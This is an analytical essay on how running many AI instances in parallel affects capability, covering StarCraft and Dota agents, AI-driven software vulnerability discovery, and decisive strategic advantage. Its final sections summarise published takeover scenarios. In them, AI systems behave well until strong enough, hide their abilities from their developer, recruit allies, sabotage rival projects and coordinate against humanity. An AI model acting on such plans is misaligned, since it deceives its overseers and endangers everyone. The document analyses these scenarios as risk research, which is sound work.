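Such a test would measure the exponent but not how fast ideas get harder. Measuring that would require observing the loop itself to see whether each doubling of software efficiency takes more or less time than the last while the chips and human staff stay the same. Companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so an observer has to subtract the effect of the added chips and staff. METR attempted part of this for Anthropic and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025.

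## Fighting on several fronts in StarCraft and Dota

Controlled comparisons are easier in games because every match has a winner and developers can change how much of the battlefield a program sees without changing the rest of the game. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat professional players at games that often involve fighting in several places at once. Each was a network trained on a single game, not a language model, so its breadth was limited to handling many fronts within that game.

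AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which two players each build a base, gather resources and command an army that may have hundreds of units. Both play at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A human player also views the map through a camera that shows about one screenful at a time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the result as an "economy of attention", because a player who watches one battle neglects other battles or the base.

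The first version of AlphaStar received a list of all the visible units on the map, so it did not have to move a camera to see them. In December 2018, it beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. TLO was not playing his usual race, one of three in the game, but MaNa was among the ten strongest players of his race.

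### An attack from three sides

In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar's army was mostly Stalkers, while MaNa had many Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into groups, attacked from three sides at once while controlling the units in each group very precisely, and won. Irpan (2019) suggested that relying so heavily on Stalkers may work only for a player with superhuman control.

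Many viewers complained that this control, rather than better strategy, had won the matches. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, as saying that AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution". DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged only 277 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390. But an average can hide short bursts, and Slashdot also quotes Ars Technica's estimate that DeepMind's limits would have allowed 50 actions in a single second.

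*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines recordings of the games to see what the players' actions were. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar reached its peak during the battle that probably decided the game, when almost every action mattered.

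Korzekwa reviewed recordings of professional tournaments and found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. He was not confident that anyone had exceeded 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every win against MaNa. Korzekwa is not an expert player, and he had to judge for himself which actions belonged to combat. Still, the gap is large, and his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the result is more convincing than DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar won by making better decisions.

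AlphaStar saw the whole visible map at every step but chose one action at a time, though one action could direct a whole group of units. To fight on three fronts, it switched quickly between them. At 500 actions a minute, split evenly, it could take about 2.8 actions a second on each front. A person at 350 could take about 1.9 and would also have to move the camera. Over whole games, AlphaStar shifted its focus about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the two professionals, so any advantage in switching must have come in short bursts.

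### Playing with a camera

After these matches, DeepMind trained two new agents for seven days, one that saw the whole map and one that had to move a camera. The camera agent ended up almost as strong. This is the most direct measurement of how much the wider view helped, and it suggests that it helped little. However, the ratings came from DeepMind's internal leaderboard, where the opponents were other AlphaStar agents, which may not exploit a narrow view as well as a person would.

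MaNa then beat a prototype that used a camera in an exhibition match in January 2019. Korzekwa thought the prototype was less likely than the earlier agents to split its forces and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. That is what one would expect if a wide view helps an agent fight on several fronts.

But the prototype had also trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. DeepMind's agents with the shorter training lost to those with the longer training 94% of the time, so that difference alone could explain the defeat. MaNa had also played AlphaStar five times by then, and he won by exploiting an obvious flaw in how the agent managed its units.

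*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, October 2019) reported results for a version of AlphaStar with a camera and tighter limits on its actions. It could take at most 22 different actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, although the game counts actions somewhat differently. According to DeepMind (2019), TLO had helped to set the limits. The camera did not quite match a human player's view, since AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map.

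This version played anonymously on the public European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. TLO called its play "incredibly impressive" but not superhuman, as PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* reports.

AlphaStar therefore did not need superhuman attention to play very well, but under more humanlike limits it no longer looked unbeatable. It is unclear how much the camera contributed to that difference, because DeepMind also changed the action limits, maps and races, and the opponents were different.

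In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Using the camera lowered the agent's performance, and so did a stricter limit on actions. To their surprise, a looser limit also lowered it. They suggest that an agent allowed to act faster may spend its training perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

Attending to many things at once did not prevent elementary mistakes either. Korzekwa looked at public-server games in which people believed they had played AlphaStar. Their opponent sometimes trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, or kept using tactics that were plainly failing.

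### Five copies with a shared reward

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI Five controlled its team with five copies of one network. The copies had identical weights and nearly identical inputs, because teammates in Dota share what they can see. Each copy kept its own memory of the game, and an extra input specified which hero it controlled.

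Unlike the agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, the copies could not send each other messages. Irpan (2018) had expected each copy to need at least to know what the others had just done, and was surprised that an early version managed without this. The final version had a narrow link between the copies. Each copy turned its input into a long list of numbers, and for each position in the first quarter of that list, every copy received the highest value among the five. This could pass on details that differed between heroes, such as their immediate surroundings, but not what was in a copy's memory. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the team needed those details.

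The copies probably had less need for messages because their weights were identical. If one copy favours attacking a tower, the other four are likely to favour it too, since they run the same network on almost the same data. The copies had also trained together, mostly against their own latest version, so each had learned to play alongside the others.

Training also has to give a copy a reason to help its teammates. OpenAI did this with a setting called team spirit, written $\tau$. If hero $i$ earns a reward of $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the copy controlling that hero receives

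$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose a hero loses 1 point by sacrificing itself and a teammate gains 3. The other three heroes get nothing, so the team's average is 0.4. The copy controlling the first hero receives −1 if $\tau = 0$, so it learns to avoid such sacrifices, and 0.4 if $\tau = 1$, so it learns to make them. Its reward for the sacrifice is positive only if $\tau$ is above about 0.71. OpenAI started training with $\tau$ at 0.3, because a copy learns the effects of its own actions more easily when its reward depends less on its teammates' rewards, and later raised it to 1.

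To look for signs of this coordination, Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from each copy's memory, whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In a game against OG, the reigning world champions, all five predictions sometimes rose before a joint attack. At other times, one or two stayed low, and those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. So the copies could split up across the map without discussing it, although much of their success came from bringing heroes together for large battles. They also moved heroes across the map more often than people usually do.

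OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professional teams at Dota's annual championship in August 2018. In April 2019, it beat OG 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

Both sides played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units at once. Simple hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as what to buy. Each copy therefore had less to control than AlphaStar did, and the system's breadth came mainly from running five copies.

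### General models in strategy games

Researchers have since tried language models on StarCraft II. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026) reports that describing the whole state of the game takes so many tokens that the model cannot respond in time. Writing out a chain of thought also takes time. If a model writes 25 tokens a second and reasons for 500 tokens before each order, it gives one order every 20 seconds. With three fronts to look after, it returns to each once a minute. The final AlphaStar typically waited about 0.37 seconds before looking at the game again.

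Three instances, one for each front, could each give an order every 20 seconds, but they would then have to coordinate. Shorter descriptions also help. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) presents a test that groups units and sorts them by how close they are, which shortens the text but loses some detail about each battle.

That test lets language models play full games against each other with any of the three races. *RTSGameBench* (2026) tests models that can also interpret images. But win rate over full games is a poor measure of breadth, because a model can handle its battles well and still lose through bad economic decisions. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* compares its test with three earlier ones on four features, none of which is the number of fronts.

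Measuring breadth would require keeping the total forces and the time limit constant while varying whether the fighting happens in one, two or four places. If a model's results worsened faster than human players' as the number of places rose, limited attention would be the likely cause. The same design would suit a war game, with theatres of war in place of battles and perhaps a day for each decision instead of a few seconds.

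### Games and other contests

In StarCraft, a program plays against one person who has to watch every front. An army has a commander and staff for each front, so attacking it in three places does not stretch one person's attention in the same way. Dota is closer to the army's situation because OG had a person for every hero. OpenAI Five's victory over OG is therefore better evidence that copies of a network can coordinate as well as an experienced human team. Its average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than is typical for people, may also have helped it win.

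Both sides in these games also start with equal forces. Korzekwa notes that a StarCraft player with the weaker army can often win through better control, but in an evenly matched game the armies seldom differ much in strength. The number of fronts a player can manage may matter far less when one side starts with ten times the resources.

The biggest difference is practice. Some AlphaStar agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft, or about ten million games, and learned the result of each game within minutes. Berner and colleagues think their methods could work in any contest between two teams with directly opposed interests, if developers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it in parallel. A trade dispute does not meet those conditions, because both sides can gain from a settlement and no simulator reproduces the governments involved.

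Even a change to the rules of Dota required more training. A new version of the game came out during the project, and OpenAI switched to it eight days before the match against OG. It could do so only because it had developed ways to transfer a trained network to a changed game. The publisher had written down the new rules, and OpenAI could practise under them before the match.

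## Searching the world's software for flaws

Computer security is a contest with real consequences, but as in a game, an AI agent can test its ideas repeatedly, running a program as often as it likes to see whether anything goes wrong. A flaw in a web browser usually has little to do with one in a hospital's database, so thousands of agents can search different programs at once without talking to each other, as the agents did with the mouse genes.

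A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading private data or taking over a server. Whoever finds one can use it to break in or report it to the program's maintainers, who can fix it. Publicly known vulnerabilities normally get an entry in CVE, an international list.

That list has grown much faster than expected. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In February, an association of security teams had expected about 59,000 for 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI. Some of the growth comes from VulnCheck and GitHub adding old records, according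 to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

Companies are fixing far more flaws, and changes in how flaws are recorded cannot explain the increase. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025, and one update to Google Chrome fixed 433, up from 11.

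VulnCheck finds that attackers still use only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, but because the total has doubled, the number they use has risen from about 670 to about 1,400. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's security researchers, who count far fewer exploited flaws, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. A US government catalogue, however, showed no rise by July. Attackers are probably using more flaws than before, but it is hard to say how many more.

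### From a finding to a fix

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and software projects access to its restricted Mythos models so that they can find flaws in their own code. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and publishes a running count. The flaws it has made public come from very different programs, including an encryption library, an office suite, an antivirus scanner and a database. These are Anthropic (2026)'s figures for 2 November:

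| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Not every flaw went through every stage, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review. Even so, fewer than 2% of the possible flaws have led to a fix. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

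VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had reached maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The magazine asked Anthropic for comment and had received none when it published.

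Anthropic's own pages contain a partial answer to the criticism. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since repaired, whether or not they replied. About 400 of the 4,866 have therefore probably been repaired. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products. Even by the higher count, however, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known fix.

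The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also misreads these as flaws that someone else found first. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries repeat something the search had already found, so the number of findings, like the number of agents, exaggerates the search's breadth.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The other nine were undecided. But testers who examined 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's automatic scanner judged only one to be invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security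 scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Results evidently vary a great deal between projects, and maintainers have to check each report to find out whether it is valid.

Flaws are fixed faster when whoever finds them also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one release of its Firefox browser, and Google had found 401 of the 433 in Chrome. Anthropic's ledger omits fixes that Glasswing's partners make in their own products, so it understates the project's results. The backlog it records comes from open-source software, where a company with thousands of agents relies on people it does not employ to fix what it finds.

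### If the search became ten times faster

On 22 May, Anthropic's count stood at 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known fixes, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next 164 days, the company reported 3,491 more flaws, about 21 a day, while maintainers fixed 532, about 3.2 a day. The backlog tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

If the number of reports per day is $r$, the number of fixes is $f$ and the backlog starts at $B_0$, then after $t$ days it is

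$$B(t) = B_0 + (r - f)\,t.$$

At the current rates, the backlog would reach about 7,400 after another 164 days, and maintainers would need six years to clear it if no new reports arrived. With ten times as many reports and the same number of fixes, it would reach about 38,800, or 33 years of work. The extra reports would make the software no safer, because repair is the sequential step in Amdahl's law and maintainers would still fix 3.2 flaws a day.

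Reviewers could not check enough flaws to increase reports tenfold, so most of the extra flaws would wait at Anthropic for review. Some maintainers have already asked the company to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Anthropic's scanner avoids the delay by sending unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, but their maintainers must then do the checking.

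Maintainers would gain far more from choosing the right flaws to fix than from working faster. If attackers would ever use only 1.4% of the 213 flaws reported each day, maintainers would need to fix only about three a day, slightly fewer than they already do. But those three are hard to recognise in advance, and Claude's severity ratings are not much help. In an analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% such a rating.

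Attackers, meanwhile, need no maintainers. Suppose they have a 1% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, and that it stays open for three months. They find it in time with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%.$$

If faster search raises the monthly chance to 10%, the probability rises to 27%. To bring it back to 3%, defenders would have to close the flaw within about nine days. A tenfold improvement in search that both sides share therefore hurts defenders unless they also repair flaws about ten times faster.

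The backlog need not grow forever. Old programs contain a limited number of flaws, and AI systems can both find flaws and write fixes. But someone has to check that each fix breaks nothing else, and then everyone who uses the program has to install it.

### Four days in October

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP that could let an outsider take over a website without a password. The faulty code had existed since at least 2012. Three teams using AI then found the problem independently within about five weeks, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.

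The organisation responsible for fixing the flaw had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the organisation had known of the underlying weakness for two years without considering it urgent, and had debated how to fix it without breaking other software.

Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before they were public. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) says it is unclear whether any such attempt succeeded on a real system. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers leaked. That evening, PHP brought its release forward by a day, and Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, scanning tools named after the flaws appeared at 03:59 the next morning, and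 more than 100 internet addresses were using them by the time PHP released the fix at 14:00.

ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the Metropolitan Police in London, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. The website of Australia's cyber security agency, which carried the official advice on what to do, did the same.

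Installing the fix was highly parallel work. The hosting company Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, although the oldest versions took until the next day. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes installing the fix for more than six million websites. Eight of the PHP versions involved had no official fix, so the company's engineers had to write their own. Sites without such a host were worse off, since 73% of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported.

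Three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attempts are easy to overcount. About a third of the traffic that Fastly examined was labelled as defensive by its senders, and Webglobe's technical director said it would be untrue to claim to have repelled thousands of attacks, because most were only checks for vulnerable servers. Some break-ins may also go uncounted because they leave no trace. Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026) mentions one campaign, tentatively linked to China, that took control of 25 systems.

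Defenders seem to have won this race, partly because attacking many sites was harder than it looked. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* argues that an attacker has to adapt the method to each target. It tested whether five models could adapt a working attack to an isolated copy of a realistic website. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. Three open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, all failed, one of them after more than 20 hours.

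These times come from a single target, so they are only a rough guide. But if other sites took as long, a thousand instances of Mythos 5.1 could adapt the attack to nearly 7,000 sites a day. An attacker with that model and enough chips could have worked on far more sites at once than the actual attackers apparently could.

### Who gained

Defenders who got strong models early and could repair their own code, such as Mozilla, have benefited most clearly. In June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to Mythos, but the security executive Jeff Williams warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* that most organisations "still remediate at human speed". Finding more flaws at first only adds to these organisations' work.

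Attackers with ordinary access have become faster. The average time they take to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to a security executive quoted by Business Standard. Google's researchers think attackers mostly use AI to study flaws that defenders have already announced and fixed, then attack those who haven't installed the fix. An AI research agent found one such flaw, which one group was exploiting within four days of its announcement and five more within a week. Defenders' discoveries can therefore help attackers when fixes are installed slowly. Google has also caught an attacker with a method for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It believes AI developed the method, and it may have stopped the attacker before a planned large-scale attack. However, *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) says that fake AI-written attack code is now common,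 and that many public collections contain no attack code at all.

The benefit to the companies that own the restricted models is more ambiguous. Anthropic has a list of more than 30,000 possible flaws that outside firms have not reviewed. If most are real, the list would be formidable in the hands of an owner who wanted to attack. Reporting the flaws gives up that advantage, which secrecy would preserve for a while.

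Such a collection would also lose value as others found or fixed the same flaws. Three teams found the PHP flaws within five weeks of each other, and another company had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it, as VulnCheck noted in June. If others found or fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws in a secret collection each month, only 28% of it would still be usable after a year. VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5%, so many others are searching as well.

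An owner could replace the lost flaws with new ones for as long as its model remained better than everyone else's. Its lead would then depend more on the gap between models than on the flaws it had already found, and Hacktron's test suggests that this gap still mattered in October. CVE counts include only disclosed flaws, and counts of exploited flaws include only attacks that someone has noticed, so a government that kept its discoveries secret and used them sparingly could be far ahead without its lead showing in either count.

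## From breadth to decisive strategic advantage

A secret lead in finding software flaws would be valuable, but dominating the world would require much more. According to the EA Forum entry on decisive strategic advantage, domination may be far harder than threatening to destroy the world, because the winner may have to be safe from both present and future attacks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known account of how an AI system could reach that position, and breadth is only one part of that account.

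### Three kinds of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises three ways he describes in which a mind could far exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person's mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, just as people can do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it.

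Running thousands of instances of a model is a step towards collective superintelligence, which is best at tasks that divide into parts. Bostrom argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the others, so in the long run they could all do the same work.

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, doubts that having more minds is as good as having a faster one. A person working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. She suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because it does not have to divide the task or spend time communicating. Groups do benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

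Bostrom also lists advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. Their components could run ten million times as fast as neurons and exchange signals about two million times as fast, and skull size would not limit how many components they had. People could edit the software and copy it at will. The copies might share goals and, in some designs, memories. Copying and shared memories help with breadth, while faster components mainly provide speed.

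His argument that superior intelligence brings power relies on quality of intelligence. He attributes humanity's dominance over other species to slightly better mental faculties, which improved the transmission of culture. A participant in the discussion *Superintelligence 8* asked whether the crucial improvement was in general intelligence or only in storing and communicating information. If it was in communication, people owe their dominance largely to combining the results of many minds, and the example supports collective superintelligence at least as well as quality superintelligence.

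### How large a lead is decisive

According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks that a lead of a few months could be enough for a strongly superintelligent system to stop all its competitors. It could then establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Whether a lead is decisive depends largely on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours or weeks, the first system may complete it before any other has started. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that extrapolating from language models suggests a takeoff of months or years, in which several projects could advance at the same time.

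In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), readers tried to quantify the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader thought the requirement was overstated, because the team might need to overpower only the armies, or could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano doubted that theft would favour the AI's owner and thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant company's assets by force.

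He did accept that a rapid and unexpected change could be decisive. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Even a large military lead may go unused. In the early Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it, but the essay counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it, so the test is stricter for a democracy than for a terrorist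 group.

An attack might also have failed. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

### What other accounts depend on

Long before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) listed advantages that artificial minds might have over people. One of these, "agglomerativity", includes breadth. AIs could pass thoughts, memories and skills to each other directly, and one AI could run several threads of thought to simulate different points of view. But Yudkowsky uses agglomerativity to argue for one large mind over many small ones. He writes that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

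Other items on his list concern speed and quality. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can execute billions of sequential steps in that time. A fast computer can imitate parallel work by switching between tasks, but neurons cannot pool their parallel work to make a single thought faster. An AI could also add hardware and improve its own design, and each improvement might make the next one easier.

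Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) relies much more on numbers. He argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumes that training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

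$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years},$$

or about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

Karnofsky's argument requires the AIs to share a goal, but not to have superior intelligence. He assumes that they coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. Secrecy also matters, because people could shut down the servers if they recognised the threat early. He replies that the AIs could behave well until they were strong enough, and could recruit human allies to obtain property and servers outside the control of the AIs' owners.

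In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a system called Sable with far greater breadth than any current instance. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written to accompany a video version, quotes the main figures. Sable runs on 200,000 graphics chips for 16 hours and thinks 100 vectors a second on each. Like Coconut's continuous thoughts, these lists of numbers take the place of written words. The total is

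$$200{,}000 \times 100 \times 57{,}600 \approx 1.15 \text{ trillion vectors},$$

about nine times the number of tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes, in less than a fifth of the time.

Sable is also more unified than those agents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to 200,000 brains that share memories and what they learn, rather than to 200,000 people talking. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable uses about 13,000 parallel thought processes on the mathematics problems its developer set, and the rest to acquire knowledge and improve its own thinking. In the video, however, Sable runs as separate copies and reasons in tokens, like current models. The video's makers argue that AI could become dangerous without major new designs.

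Breadth gives Sable time to think, but it also needs secrecy to stay safe. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, because the proof would attract attention. It later spreads through its developer's customers, gathers money and allies, and sabotages competing projects. After three years, it finally understands itself well enough to redesign itself, and the quality of its reasoning then matters more than its breadth. Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations. They predict only that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI, so showing that one step is implausible does not refute them.

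*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, depends more on how quickly AIs produce a better model than on how many copies do the research. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AIs that can do AI research, running many copies of them. According to a summary of the scenario, these AIs eventually make research ten times as fast. At that speed, a lead of three to nine months is worth two and a half to seven and a half years of ordinary progress.

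Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about states in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that whichever state leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, partly because it will have billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians.

### The argument in four premises

None of these accounts rests on breadth alone. To see how much breadth could contribute, it helps to state the argument separately. This is a reconstruction, and none of the authors puts it in exactly this form:

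1. The system can pursue many lines of reasoning at once.
2. It can combine their results.
3. The results take effect faster than others can respond.
4. No rival has comparable breadth.

The conclusion that the system, or whoever controls it, can overpower all rivals follows only if the lines of reasoning also concern things that bring power. An atlas of mouse genes, for example, satisfies much of the list but threatens no one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs Bostrom's much longer argument in a similar way and identifies his treatment of the nature of intelligence as the argument's biggest problem. The argument from breadth avoids part of that problem because it needs only many competent lines of reasoning.

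### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Even if a single network cannot pursue many lines of reasoning at once, many instances can, as the gene project showed, and the argument works just as well with separate instances. But each line of reasoning needs chips, and the computing capacity one instance is using is not available to another.

Suppose that a leader has enough chips for 10,000 agents, a rival has enough for 1,000, and both use the same model. The rival puts all its agents on one problem, such as protecting its networks. The leader works on that problem as well, but divides its agents equally among $L$ problems. With the parallelisability exponent $\lambda$, the leader's speed on the rival's problem, relative to the rival's, is

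$$\left(\frac{10{,}000/L}{1{,}000}\right)^{\lambda} = \left(\frac{10}{L}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$. Total progress is the sum of the speeds on all the problems.

| Problems the leader works on | Agents on each | Leader's speed on the rival's problem (rival = 1) | Leader's total progress (one problem = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
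| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 10 |

Spreading out over more problems increases the leader's total progress, because small teams waste less effort. But with more than ten problems, the leader falls behind wherever the rival has concentrated. The limit is ten because the leader has ten times as many chips as the rival, and it is the same for any positive $\lambda$.

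But the leader doesn't have to divide its agents equally. It could put 2,000 on the rival's problem, work 1.4 times as fast there, and still have 8,000 for everything else. It could also move agents quickly, as OpenAI did during the Navier–Stokes run. Both require knowing what the rival is working on, so secrecy can help the weaker side as well as the stronger one.

A limited supply of chips also forces a trade-off between breadth, speed and quality. Roughly, the number of copies times the tokens each generates per second times the computation per token cannot exceed the available computing power. A model that uses ten times as much computation per token and runs twice as fast leaves room for a twentieth as many copies. An owner might well prefer those few copies for a problem that needs a new idea.

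This limit matters in a contest even with the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's figures, which are enough to put 300,000 on each of a thousand problems. The outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides, and a rival that had trained a similar system would have a similar stock of chips and could run about as many copies.

### Combining the results

A large group can produce more than its members can use. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, the reader PhilGoetz argues that this has happened to science. Using four lists of important discoveries, he found that the number of discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. By his estimate, the number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total number of important discoveries hardly changed. He thinks scientists can recognise and pass on only a limited number of discoveries, however many people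 are making them.

Others on the page offered a simpler explanation, that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One described research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple, but each one he did after that was much harder than the last. He also asked whether science would continue at its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That is a good objection to the strongest form of PhilGoetz's claim, but limited attention could still be part of the explanation.

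AI agents would have a similar problem. Suppose that 10,000 agents each write a report of 5,000 tokens, and that one agent can hold a million tokens in its context. The reports contain 50 million tokens, so the agent can fit only 200 of them in its context at once, or 2%. Summaries of 100 tokens would all fit. But if the connection between a drug trial and a software fault depends on a detail about dosage records, a summary of either may well leave that detail out.

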